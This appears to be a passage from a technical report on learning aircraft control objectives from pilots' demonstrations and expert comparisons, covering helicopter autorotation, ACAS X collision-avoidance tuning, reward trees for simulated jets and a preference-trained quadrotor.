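The group's work on engine failure shows that an expert's way of flying may not suit a computer. A helicopter without engine power can still land by autorotation, in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning during the descent. Near the ground, the pilot pitches the nose up to slow the helicopter, then uses the energy left in the rotor to cushion the landing.

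The researchers based the target for the slowing phase on the pilot's best demonstration, but made it slower because they concluded that this was safer for the computer. The pilot could judge height better than the computer, and preferred to arrive fast and convert forward speed into rotor speed at just the right moment. The computer could measure rotor speed more accurately, so it needed less forward speed in reserve. With the slower trajectory, the computer made 25 autorotation landings without damaging the helicopter.

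An algorithm given only the recordings could not have made this change, because the recordings don't include the pilot's reason for coming in fast. The same problem could arise whenever an aircraft's sensors are better or worse than its pilot's senses.

### Situations the pilot never demonstrated

The learned objective applies to one manoeuvre on one small helicopter and mostly reflects one pilot's flying. The pilot's demonstrations provide little reason to trust the reward function's scores when the helicopter is far from the target trajectory.

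On a windy day, a gust pushed the helicopter so far off course during a tic-toc that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back. It recovered because the computer replanned the next two seconds of flight 20 times a second, using the dynamics model and penalties the researchers had chosen. A pilot might have preferred to abandon the manoeuvre and climb away, but the objective could not represent that preference.

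The group extended its demonstrations to one new manoeuvre, "chaos", in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its own vertical axis, here at 320 degrees per second. The pilot demonstrated only ordinary flips. The researchers then rewrote the control problem so that the flips no longer depended on where the nose pointed, and added the spin separately. For longer missions, they suggest building a library of short manoeuvres and using a planner to put them in order. The planner would need its own objective for choosing between manoeuvres, which demonstrations of single manoeuvres don't supply.

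Abbeel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that covers changes in the helicopter's weight, its engine or the air density. They argue, based on many successful flights and simulations, that their controller is nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most of the manoeuvres. They also point out that human pilots come with no better guarantee. Their argument is reasonable for a model helicopter supervised by a safety pilot, but an airliner would need much stronger evidence. A controller that crashed in one landing out of ten would still have a 7 percent chance of completing 25 landings in a row. Coates told Communications of the ACM that the biggest hurdle for autonomous helicopters was regulation. At the time, the FAA approved flights by unmanned aircraft case by case and usually required the operator to keep them in sight.

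A later thesis, *Trajectory Learning for Highly Aerobatic Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, applied the Stanford algorithm to a fixed-wing drone. Another group, working on simulated aerobatics, started from a trajectory that a user had drawn up and trained the program to modify the parts it could not yet fly, which reduces the need for an expert's recordings.

Demonstrations are harder to obtain for last-second escapes from mid-air collisions. Flying two airliners at each other to record the pilots' responses would be too dangerous, so the designers of a collision avoidance system have to consult experts in another way.

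## ACAS X: expert preferences in a collision avoidance standard

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft in the last minute before a possible collision. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US government, designed its logic for the FAA by writing a cost function and having a computer minimise it. During development, they asked aviation experts to choose between candidate versions. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization* (Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer, 2015) presents the method, and *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) describes in detail how the team used it.

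The experts compared simulated results because real collisions are too rare to learn from. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives a collision rate for jet transports of about one per 650 million flight hours.

### From rules to costs

The FAA intends ACAS X to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners already carry. TCAS issues traffic alerts, which warn pilots that a nearby aircraft may become a threat, and resolution advisories, which instruct them how to avoid it, for example by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. To choose an advisory, TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and compares a standard climb with a standard descent. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough.

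Engineers added many more rules to cope with poor measurements and unpredictable pilots, and the logic became hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. Rules can also miss a case, as they did in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. One pilot had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS advisory to climb. The other pilot was also descending, as TCAS had advised, and the rules did not allow TCAS to reverse that advice.

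For ACAS X, the engineers specify what they want to avoid and let a computer work out when to alert. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain the procedure:

1. The engineers describe an encounter with a few variables. Lepird lists five: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advisory now in force, and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. Dividing these into small steps can produce as many as 10 million states.
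2. A probabilistic model gives the chance of moving from each state to every other state under each advisory. It allows for pilots who respond quickly, slowly or not as expected.
3. The engineers assign a large cost to a near mid-air collision, which means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assign small costs to alerting the pilots, and further costs to reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb or descent.
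4. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, one time step after another, to find the advisory with the lowest expected cost in every state.

The last step is called dynamic programming. If $J(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from state $s$, $c(s,a)$ the immediate cost of advisory $a$, and $P$ the probability of each next state $s'$, the computer solves

$$J(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J(s') \Big].$$

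Suppose the penalty is 1 for a near-collision and 0.01 for an alert. In some state, the chance of a near-collision is 3 percent if the pilots hear nothing and 0.5 percent if they hear "climb". The expected penalty is 0.03 for silence and 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 for the climb advisory, so the computer issues the advisory. If the alert penalty were 0.03 instead, the advisory's total would be 0.035 and the computer would stay silent. A higher alert penalty prevents many unnecessary warnings, but it also leaves pilots without a warning in some encounters that end in a near-collision.

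The real calculation also includes the option of waiting. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, it can be best to delay the alert for a few seconds until it is clearer which one will end up higher, because an early advisory might have to be reversed. TCAS has no such delay, and many engineers who had worked on TCAS for years were surprised to see one in ACAS X.

The result is a table that took about 10 minutes to compute on a desktop computer in 2012 and filled about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second, as a set of possible states, each with a probability. For each advisory, it looks up the expected cost in every possible state and averages these costs, weighted by probability. It then issues the advisory with the lowest average. Changing a cost therefore means computing a new table and loading it onto the aircraft,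 but the software that reads the table stays the same.

### Fifteen months of tuning

A cost function that counted only near-collisions would make ACAS X alert too often to be useful. TCAS already has this problem. According to Holland and colleagues, more than 80 percent of its recorded alerts in the United States occur during normal operations. About half occur when two aircraft pass each other with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet.

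Holland's team tuned the costs over nine versions in fifteen months. After simulating each version, they listed where it did worse than they wanted, worked out which costs were responsible, and changed them by hand or with an optimisation program. The first version reversed its own advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the cost of a reversal and prohibited a second one by making its cost infinite.

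The first three versions also gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind, which tell pilots to start climbing or descending. No existing penalty addressed this directly, so the engineers added one that grows with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Like the engineers who adjusted the driving and landing objectives described earlier, they changed the function until they liked the behaviour, but they tested it on far more situations and had TCAS as a benchmark.

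By its ninth version, ACAS X gave at most about half as many alerts as TCAS and about a third as many reversals. For every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen with no system, the simulations predicted 36 with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. About eight of those 15 would be new ones caused by the system's advice.

### Twelve weights from five designs

Lepird's study addressed a later stage of tuning, in which a program searched for the best values of the eight most important penalties in the cost function. Simulating one set of values took about 20 minutes on 512 networked computers, so the program fitted a statistical approximation to the results so far and used it to pick a promising set to simulate next. It then refitted the approximation with the new result and repeated the process.

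Such a search needs a single score to maximise, but the team measured each candidate on twelve metrics of safety and operational suitability. Lepird combined them as

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{12} p_i\,u_i,$$

where $u_i$ scores metric $i$ against a target and $p_i$ is its weight. The experts' choices determined these weights, not the penalties themselves. The weights influenced the search, the search set the penalties, and the penalties determined the table.

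Lepird inferred the weights with a model much like Bradley-Terry, except that it also lets experts call two designs equally good. The method starts from the engineers' guesses at the weights and updates them after each answer.

Lepird's program chooses questions by estimating how much each would reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights. If $H$ measures that uncertainty (its technical name is entropy) and $r$ is one of the three possible answers, the program picks the pair of designs with the smallest

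$$\sum_{r} P(r)\,H(\text{weights} \mid r).$$

If the weight on alerts is already fairly certain but the weight on reversals isn't, the program tends to pick two designs that differ in their reversals. Lepird tested this method on a simulated expert that answered according to three known weights. The method recovered the weights faster than asking random questions did, both when the simulated expert was always right and when it made mistakes.

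A small trial on ACAS X used one expert's preferences, two penalties and two metrics: the near-collision rate and the alert rate. The engineers' first guess gave near-collisions 99 percent of the weight. After the expert compared designs from the first 50 simulations, that weight fell to 51 percent. Each weight applies to a score measured against that metric's own target, so the nearly even split doesn't mean the expert thought a near-collision was about as bad as an alert. Lepird then continued the search separately with the old and new weights. The old weights produced designs that were safe but alerted too much, while the new ones came closer to the balance the expert wanted.

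For the main study, Lepird took five of the best designs from several weeks of searching and asked for preferences between them. The respondents came from the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations. They also commented on five metrics of the designs, which the table lists.

| Metric | Experts' comment | Weight before | Weight after | Mean result before | Mean result after |
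|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better than expected | 0.075 | 0.054 | 2.567 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.566 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | Better than expected | 0.225 | 0.093 | 2.227 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.228 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | Improve, at the expense of 1 and 2 if necessary | 0.123 | 0.147 | 0.498 | 0.466 |
| 4 | Improve, at the expense of 1 and 2 if necessary | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.464 | 0.427 |
| 12 | Needs improvement | 0.050 | 0.232 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

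The weights shifted in line with the comments, and metrics 3, 4 and 12 improved with almost no change in metrics 1 and 2. The FAA's programme managers liked the new balance. But Lepird acknowledges that some improvement was likely anyway, because the second search started where the first had stopped, and that the team lacked the resources to repeat the search with the old weights for comparison.

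Five designs are also too few to determine twelve weights. They can differ from one another in at most four independent ways, so the experts' choices could provide information about at most four combinations of the weights. Estimates of any other combinations depended on the engineers' initial guesses. Lepird reports using the method several more times, which would have added information.

Outsiders can't check the result either, because Lepird left out the metrics' names to avoid putting the sponsor's priorities "on public trial". Metrics 5, 7 and 9 rose by 15, 33 and 9 percent after the weights changed, but without knowing what they measure, readers can't tell whether the experts would have accepted those increases.

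The team set the traffic alerts without any weights. The main tradeoff was between the number of alerts pilots hear and the number of surprises, meaning advisories with no alert at least six seconds earlier, so a program could plot the best achievable combinations as a curve. On the first curve, matching TCAS on the number of alerts would have tripled the surprises. The engineers found that the alerting rule required two conditions to hold together, which delayed alerts when two aircraft approached head-on at the same altitude. They changed the rule so that either condition was enough. FAA experts then picked a point on the new curve with 13 surprises, the same as TCAS, and 1,056 alerts, compared with 1,224 for TCAS.

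No set of weights could have achieved this under the old rule, because the first curve showed the best results possible with that rule. Engineers can learn from comparisons which of the available designs the experts prefer, but not whether a better design exists outside that set.

The experts' preferences therefore had a limited influence on ACAS X. Engineers decided which events to penalize, chose the metrics and targets, and did much of the tuning before Lepird's study. Lepird's thesis, finished three years before the first ACAS X standard appeared, contains no estimate of how much the elicited weights affected the final table.

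### The evidence for acceptance

The safety case relied mainly on simulation. Holland and colleagues estimated collision risk from millions of artificial encounters, generated by a model fitted to nine months of US radar data, and used a European model as a further check. To assess nuisance alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. They also simulated particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways. ACAS X was meant to match or beat TCAS on every metric. It fell short on one, strengthening its advisories 6 percent more often. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the gentlest advice that seems safe, whereas TCAS often starts with a disruptive advisory and then weakens it.

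The replayed encounters favour ACAS X in one respect because, as Kochenderfer and colleagues describe them, TCAS had alerted in all of them. They can show which of those alerts ACAS X would avoid, but not which alerts it might add where TCAS had not alerted. The artificial encounters and simulated procedures could reveal some of these extra alerts. The team found that an earlier version of ACAS X alerted over a third more often than TCAS on parallel approaches, and built a separate table for them.

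Specialists also examined hundreds of encounters individually. They accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and made that advisory unsafe. Otherwise, they concluded that the first advisory had been wrong. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) offered another way to evaluate safety and operational suitability, by analysing a mathematical model of the system instead of relying only on sampled encounters.

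The FAA scheduled a flight test for August 2013 to check the simulations against real aircraft and equipment. The plan included normal procedures, in which pilots should hear little or nothing from the system, and staged conflicts, in which they should receive an advisory. The testers also planned to record the pilots' reactions, since pilots might ignore a system that gave safe but irritating advice.

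The US standards body RTCA published the first ACAS X standard, DO-385, in October 2018. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2018) is the European equivalent. RTCA allows a manufacturer to depart from requirements that merely reflect one way of building the system, if it can show equivalent performance and the equipment still works with other aircraft. The FAA then issued TSO-C219, a technical standard order, which sets the minimum performance for a type of equipment. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), dates the order to February 2020.

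The order classes a wrong or missing advisory as hazardous and a false one as major. Software that could cause a missing or wrong advisory without warning the crew must meet Level B of DO-178C, which has its own provisions for data tables. However, the FAA tolerates a higher probability of failure than usual for that level, because pilots also look out for traffic and controllers keep aircraft apart. These requirements cover equipment that fails or contains errors, but not whether the engineers penalized alerts too much or too little when they computed the table. The developers and their reviewers had assessed that by simulating the table's effects.

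### Where each variant stands

Approval of the standard did not quickly lead to approved equipment. In September 2023, Maggard reported that the FAA had granted no certifications under TSO-C219 and that nobody had applied for one, although the FAA had stopped accepting new applications for TCAS in March 2022. A revised order was under review. US operating rules allowed the main variant, ACAS Xa. European rules did not yet allow it, but the European authority was working on a change. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS was still the mandated system in 2025.

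| Variant | Intended for | Latest status in these sources |
|---|---|---|
| Xa | Large aircraft, replacing TCAS | Standard published in 2018 and revised in 2023; no certified equipment by September 2023 |
| Xo | Special procedures such as parallel approaches | Covered by the same standard and FAA order as Xa |
| Xu | Large unmanned aircraft | Has its own RTCA standard, DO-386; in development in 2023 |
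| sXu | Small unmanned aircraft | In development in 2023 |
| Xr | Helicopters and air taxis | In development in 2023 |
| Xp | Light aircraft and helicopters | Planned in 2013; not on the FAA's 2023 list |

SAE's *Traffic Computer, ACAS-X, and ADS-B Functionality* (2022) sets out how equipment should connect to meet the standards for Xa, Xo and Xu. The FAA has since issued requirements for radars that support Xu, as Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems* reports.

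The size of the tables is a problem for some certified computers, so researchers have trained neural networks to approximate them in less memory. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) describes a proposed remedy for the approximation errors, a hybrid design called Safety Net that saves memory while ensuring that the compressed data are correct. The original ACAS X table involves no such approximation because the computer calculates it directly from the model and the costs.

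### When preferences shape the test

Simulated encounters are useful only if the aircraft in them behave like real ones. For the US encounter model, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) had 427,367 encounters recorded by 134 radar sites. There were no such recordings for air taxis, small aircraft meant to carry passengers over cities, so Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) proposed modeling air taxi landings from an expert's choices in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*.

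They wrote a reward function with five terms and fixed the weights of two in advance. A reward of 10,000 for landing ensured that every simulated aircraft came down, and a small penalty discouraged flying backwards, which had happened in early tests. The expert's choices determine the weights of the other three terms, which penalise acceleration, abrupt changes in acceleration, and speed near the ground. The last penalty applies below 50 feet and depends on speed divided by height, so it is ten times as large at 2 feet as at 20 for the same speed.

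For each question, the program picks two plausible but clearly different sets of weights and computes the best policy for each. It then shows the expert landings by both policies from the same starting points, and the expert chooses the policy whose landings look more realistic. The program updates its estimate of the weights and asks again. After about 40 questions, the estimate was close to the correct weights. Katz and her co-authors estimate that this would take an expert about 15 minutes, including up to 15 seconds to generate each question and the time to answer it.

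The reported experiments used synthetic preferences, generated by a reward function that the researchers chose and hid from the learning program, so no expert spent those 15 minutes answering. When the researchers made 10 percent of the answers wrong at random, the result hardly changed. At 20 percent, learning slowed but still worked, and at 30 percent it failed. The tests show that the program can recover three weights when the five terms are the right ones, but not that an expert can recognise a realistic air-taxi landing before air taxis are in service.

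The final model's landings also need to vary, because real pilots don't all land the same way. Katz and colleagues vary them by choosing each action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the expected reward and $\lambda$ sets how consistently the aircraft takes the best action. The expert's answers don't determine $\lambda$, because the landings in the questions don't vary in this way. Yet $\lambda$ controls how often the model produces unusual landings, which may be the ones that test a collision avoidance system hardest. The fixed reward for landing also makes the model unlikely to produce aborted approaches, in which an air taxi climbs back into the traffic above.

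A mistake here could do more damage than a mistake in Lepird's weights. If Lepird's experts had undervalued safety, the simulations could have revealed the extra near-collisions, because the encounters came from radar data rather than from the experts. Now suppose an expert thinks air taxis will descend steeply, but operators fly long, shallow approaches through helicopter routes. Engineers could then test a collision avoidance system on a million steep descents and find very few near-collisions. Because the error would be in the test, it would affect every system evaluated with the same model. Only recordings of real air taxis, or judgements from experts who didn't help build the model, could expose it.

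### What kind of precedent this is

ACAS X shows that standards bodies and an aviation authority can accept an objective that a computer has optimised by examining the behaviour it produces. Reviewers could count the reversals, look at individual cases and compare both with TCAS, so nobody had to prove that the penalty for a reversal was correct.

That approach suited collision avoidance unusually well. Near-collisions are easy to define and count, the system can give only a small set of advisories, and TCAS provided an established standard to improve on. A landing objective learned from pilots would have to balance a softer touchdown against runway length, and counting near-collisions cannot determine the right balance. ACAS X also offers little support for preference learning itself, because the experts' choices affected only part of the tuning and the case for accepting the system did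 not depend on their weights being right.

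## Fast jets and a quadrotor: flight objectives learned from comparisons

Experts' choices influenced only part of the tuning of ACAS X, but two research groups have since learned whole flight objectives from comparisons. Bewley and colleagues, whose fifteen landing penalties were discussed earlier, learned readable objectives for three simulated fast-jet tasks, though they used a formula rather than a person to make every choice. The other group used one person's choices to teach a real 220-gram drone to fly loops, and stored the objective in neural networks that people can't read.

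### Building a reward tree

In each jet task, a computer controls a simulated jet's pitch, roll, yaw and thrust about once a second. In Follow, the jet has to turn round and join a second jet that is flying straight. In Chase, it has to keep an erratic second jet in sight and at the right distance without sinking below a safe altitude. In Land, it approaches a runway where a marker shows the ideal touchdown position. Flights last 20 timesteps, or up to 25 for a landing.

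After consulting aerospace engineers, the researchers chose 30 features to describe each timestep, including altitude, roll angle, g-force and the distance to the other jet. An objective turns these features into a reward. A weighted sum is easy to read, but it can't represent a sudden penalty below a certain altitude unless someone adds a feature for it. A neural network can represent the penalty without an extra feature, but people can't read the network.

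Bewley and his co-authors chose a decision tree as a compromise. It consists of yes-or-no questions about one feature at a time, such as whether the altitude is below 50. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which holds a fixed reward. They call this a reward tree, and their algorithm builds it in four stages:

1. Score each flight as a whole. The algorithm uses the Bradley-Terry model to find the scores that best explain which flights won their comparisons. It ignores the 30 features at this stage.
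2. Assign rewards to the leaves. The algorithm divides each flight's score equally among its timesteps, then gives each leaf the average share of the timesteps that end up there.
3. Grow the tree. Starting from a single leaf, the algorithm tries every feature and threshold, and adds the question that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. It stops when no single question helps or the tree has 100 leaves.
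4. Prune the tree. The algorithm removes questions one at a time and keeps the version with the best balance between accuracy and size.

If flight $i$ has score $g_i$ and lasts $T_i$ timesteps, of which $n_{il}$ fall in leaf $l$, the leaf's reward is

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\, g_i / T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}}.$$

Suppose two flights of 20 timesteps each have scores of −20 and −100, or −1 and −5 per timestep. If a leaf contains 15 timesteps from the first flight and 5 from the second, its reward is (15 × −1 + 5 × −5) / 20 = −2.

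Dividing the score equally is crude, because a jet that flies well for 19 seconds and then nearly hits the ground loses credit for all 20. But a choice between two flights doesn't reveal which second decided it, so the algorithm has no basis for a finer division. If the flights are varied enough, similar good seconds also appear in preferred flights, which brings their average score back up.

The algorithm learns the objective while the computer is learning to fly the jet. After each flight, the evaluator compares it with a few earlier ones, and the algorithm rebuilds the tree from scratch. The computer then uses the new tree to plan the next flight, looking ten timesteps ahead.

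### Tracing a reward back to the comparisons

Suppose a reviewer wants to know why the objective penalises low flying in Chase. The best tree for that task has 17 leaves, and Bewley and colleagues traced the penalty back through it:

1. One part of the tree asks only about distance and altitude. It leads to a low reward when the altitude is below 50.
2. That leaf covers 30 timesteps from four flights, so its reward is an average based on those flights' scores.
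3. The scores come from the comparisons. In 49 of these, one flight had visited the low-altitude leaf and the other had visited the leaf next to it. The flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf won all 49.

A reviewer who doubted the rule could show those 49 pairs to another pilot, but could not trace a fitted weight in a weighted sum to a specific set of pairs to check.

Inspecting the tree also revealed its mistakes. The formula that supplied the answers set the ideal distance to the other jet at 20, but the tree's lowest distance threshold was 43.3. One leaf gave a high reward for a position more than 73 units away. The researchers traced this to a single timestep in one of the best flights, whose high score came from other timesteps. The tree also split on features that the formula didn't use.

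Readable rules can still be hard to use, and nobody has tested whether pilots or reviewers understand these trees. Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, finished in January 2024, lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains among the remaining work.

### Results against neural networks

For each task, the researchers gave the algorithm 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights, and repeated the process ten times. They did the same with a neural network in place of the tree. Since they knew the formula behind the answers, they could measure how much worse the jet flew with a learned objective than with the formula. They report this as a regret ratio, which is 0 if the jet does as well as with the formula and 1 if it does as badly as with random controls. If the formula leads to an average return of −100 and random controls to −1,100, a regret ratio of 0.05 means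 a return of −150.

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree | Reward tree with the older growth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

These are medians over the ten repeats. The older rule added questions that made the scores within each leaf as similar as possible, and the newer one counts wrongly predicted comparisons. A negative ratio means the jet scored better with the learned objective than with the formula. The researchers think this can happen when a learned objective guides the planner better along the way, for instance by penalising a growing distance early.

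The tree came closest to the network on Land, which has the most complicated formula, and did worst on Follow, where the formula is a simple weighted sum. This may be because a tree can only approximate a smooth slope with steps, but three tasks are too few to be sure.

On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks did, but the jet flew worse with the trees. A reviewer therefore can't judge a learned objective only by how well it reproduces the pilots' answers.

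The altitude limit in Chase is another case where the flying didn't fully match the objective. The formula deducts 100 for every timestep below an altitude of 50, and the best tree had learned that threshold. The jet still went below it in 8 of 500 test flights, far too often for a safety limit. This may be partly because the tree doesn't check altitude everywhere. The researchers found a leaf that mixed good timesteps with several very bad ones, and thought it probably needed another question, perhaps about altitude. The planner also tries only a limited number of action sequences, so it can miss a safe one.

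Cutting the comparisons to 250 caused no major drop in the method's performance, and neither did wrong answers when they made up less than about 20 percent of the total. Katz and her co-authors found similar robustness in their work on air-taxi landings.

### Synthetic labels and the missing pilots

All these answers were synthetic. The researchers didn't ask any pilots because, they explain, collecting so much data from them would be costly and complicated. The results in the table required 90,000 comparisons (three tasks, three kinds of model, ten repeats and 1,000 comparisons each). At 40 seconds to watch each pair of 20-second flights, a pilot would need 1,000 hours. But a pilot could provide 250 comparisons for one task in less than three hours, so a small trial seems practical.

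Synthetic preferences made the problem easier in several ways. For example, the formulas used only features from the list of 30, so the tree always had the features it needed, whereas a real pilot might dislike something that none of them measures. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* describes a later tree-based method that doesn't need hand-crafted features, which might help.

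The simulated mistakes were also convenient ones. In one test, the formula sometimes gave random wrong answers. In another, it gave less weight to the early part of each flight, like an evaluator who mostly remembers the end. A pilot's errors could be more systematic, such as consistently favouring a technique that suits one type of aircraft.

Pilots would also disagree with one another. Bewley and colleagues suggest learning a separate tree for each expert and comparing the trees. Engineers might then find the rule on which two pilots differ, a difference that pooling their answers would hide.

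*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on the same experiments, ends with a plan to use real human preferences for aircraft handling. The 2023 paper still lists this as future work.

### What happened with real people

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) had already tried an older version of the algorithm on simpler problems. They surveyed 62 participants about four standard test problems: balancing a pole, landing a small spacecraft, crossing a maze with lava, and driving a robot car to a goal. They collected roughly 600 answers for each problem, which they equate to about an hour of one person's time.

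Learning worked almost as well on the pole and spacecraft tasks as it had with synthetic preferences, but it failed on the maze and car tasks. The car always started facing right, and goals on the right were easier to reach, so most of the successful drives in the data went straight ahead. Participants preferred drives that reached the goal, but the algorithm gave credit to everything those drives had in common. The resulting tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor, and the car sometimes drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind it.

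Researchers call this error causal confusion. For example, if all the good landings in a set took place in calm air, with little use of the rudder, the tree might penalise rudder movements that a pilot needs in a crosswind. Because Bewley and Lecue could read the tree, they found the rule about the corridor and worked out where it came from.

They also had one person compare flights while the spacecraft was still learning. In the first run, they stopped collecting answers after 100 attempts. By then the tree rewarded being close to the ground, whatever the vertical speed, so the spacecraft learned to dive, and it crashed. In a second run, they spread the same number of answers over more of the training, which gave the person time to react to what the spacecraft was doing. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the landings became softer.

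The first objective looked reasonable until the spacecraft learned to exploit it, so experts who compare landings also need to see the landings that result from their answers.

### A drone taught by one annotator

The drone researchers wanted a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, to fly powerloops, which are repeated vertical circles. They trained the policy beforehand in a simulator and learned its objective with an ensemble of five neural networks.

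Each network estimates the reward at every moment of a short clip. The average of the five is the estimated reward, and their disagreement measures how uncertain it is. If clips A and B have total estimated rewards $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and uncertainties $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

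where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the rewards are 5 and 3. If $\sigma^2$ is 1 for both clips, the probability is 92 percent. If it is 8 for both, the probability falls to 69 percent. The temperature in the Bradley-Terry model is the same for every pair, but here the prediction becomes more cautious for clips on which the networks disagree.

The training program also uses the disagreement to choose which pairs to compare and which states to explore. It picks half of the pairs because the networks disagree about them and the rest at random. It gives the drone a bonus for entering states where the reward is uncertain. Before refitting the five networks, it resets the one that predicted the newest answers worst, which helps keep them from all making the same mistakes.

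The researchers first tested this with 1,000 synthetic preferences generated from a hand-written formula, which rewards speed around the circle and penalises jerky commands and distance from the circle's plane. A policy trained directly on the formula scored 432. The ensemble method scored 382 (88 percent of that), and a standard method for learning from comparisons scored 239 (55 percent).

Each average comes from only three training runs, and the standard deviations are 191, 81 and 158. With so much variation, luck could account for some of the ensemble's advantage. In the first version of their work, the researchers said the variation had prevented them from showing statistical significance in all conditions. Adding the exploration bonus without the restarts cut the score to 154.

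They then replaced the formula with a human annotator, who saw 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips. The annotator answered "I can't tell" for 64 pairs, which left 1,000 usable answers. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or about 16 seconds per pair. The annotator also chose which saved version of the policy to fly, because there was no trusted score to rank them.

The policy flew powerloops on the real drone without any further training. With the same settings, the researchers also taught the drone a vertical figure-eight, for which nobody had written a formula. The policies trained on the powerloop formula and the one from the standard method also flew on the real drone, so the real flights show that all these objectives were good enough for a powerloop, but not which one was best.

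### The agreement figure

The researchers also checked how often the hand-written formula would have chosen the same clip as the annotator.

| | Annotator chose clip 1 | Annotator chose clip 2 | Annotator called it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula scored clip 1 higher | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Formula scored clip 2 higher | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Without the 76 ties, the annotator and the formula agreed in 323 + 238 = 561 of 924 cases, or 60.7 percent, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the annotator did a good job and the formula was inadequate. In their view, people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, including its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which a formula that scores one moment at a time can't easily capture.

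But all the answers came from one annotator, so it is unclear whether the formula misses something that most people would notice or only differs from this one person's taste. The researchers suggest using several annotators and measuring how often they agree. Until someone does that, the figure is weak evidence of how an experienced pilot would have chosen.

Some of the disagreement may also be noise. During training, the drone often got stuck after half a flip, so the annotator probably had to choose between many pairs of failed attempts. The program also picked half of the pairs because its networks' predictions for them differed, and these may have been hard for a person to judge too. The researchers could have measured the noise by showing some pairs twice. If the annotator had given the same answer 95 percent of the time, the formula would account for most of the disagreement, while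 65 percent would suggest guesswork.

Noise is probably only part of the explanation, however. If the annotator had wanted exactly what the formula rewards, 39 percent of the answers would have been mistakes. The jet and air-taxi methods stopped working well with far fewer mistakes, yet this drone learned its loop. The comparison is loose because the tasks and algorithms differ, and the annotator picked the final policy by eye.

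The low agreement also weakens the result with synthetic preferences, because the ensemble method's 88 percent was calculated with the hand-written formula, and the only person who judged the clips often disagreed with that formula.

### Trainer jets with a hand-written objective

*Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (Cilan, Demir and colleagues, 2026) comes from engineers at Turkish Aerospace, which makes the Hurjet trainer. They recorded test pilots flying loops, barrel rolls and other manoeuvres in a simulator. They then trained policies for simulated Hurjet and F-16 aircraft to follow the recordings, without asking the pilots for comparisons.

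Each recording gives a target for the jet's roll angle, heading, speed and flight-path angle (how steeply it climbs or descends) at every moment. The objective compares the jet with these targets. An error of $e$, after scaling, earns a reward of

$$1 - \frac{e}{1+e} = \frac{1}{1+e},$$

so a perfect match earns 1, an error of 1 earns a half, and an error of 3 earns a quarter. The engineers combined the four rewards in a weighted average and subtracted penalties for sudden changes in the three control surfaces and the throttle. They chose the weights separately for each manoeuvre. For a loop, they gave the flight-path angle more weight, and for a barrel roll, the roll angle.

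As in the Stanford helicopter project, the pilot's flying determines the target and the engineers decide which errors matter most. The exact weights again seem to have mattered little, since different weights produced equally capable policies after enough tuning of the learning algorithm, which could take a week.

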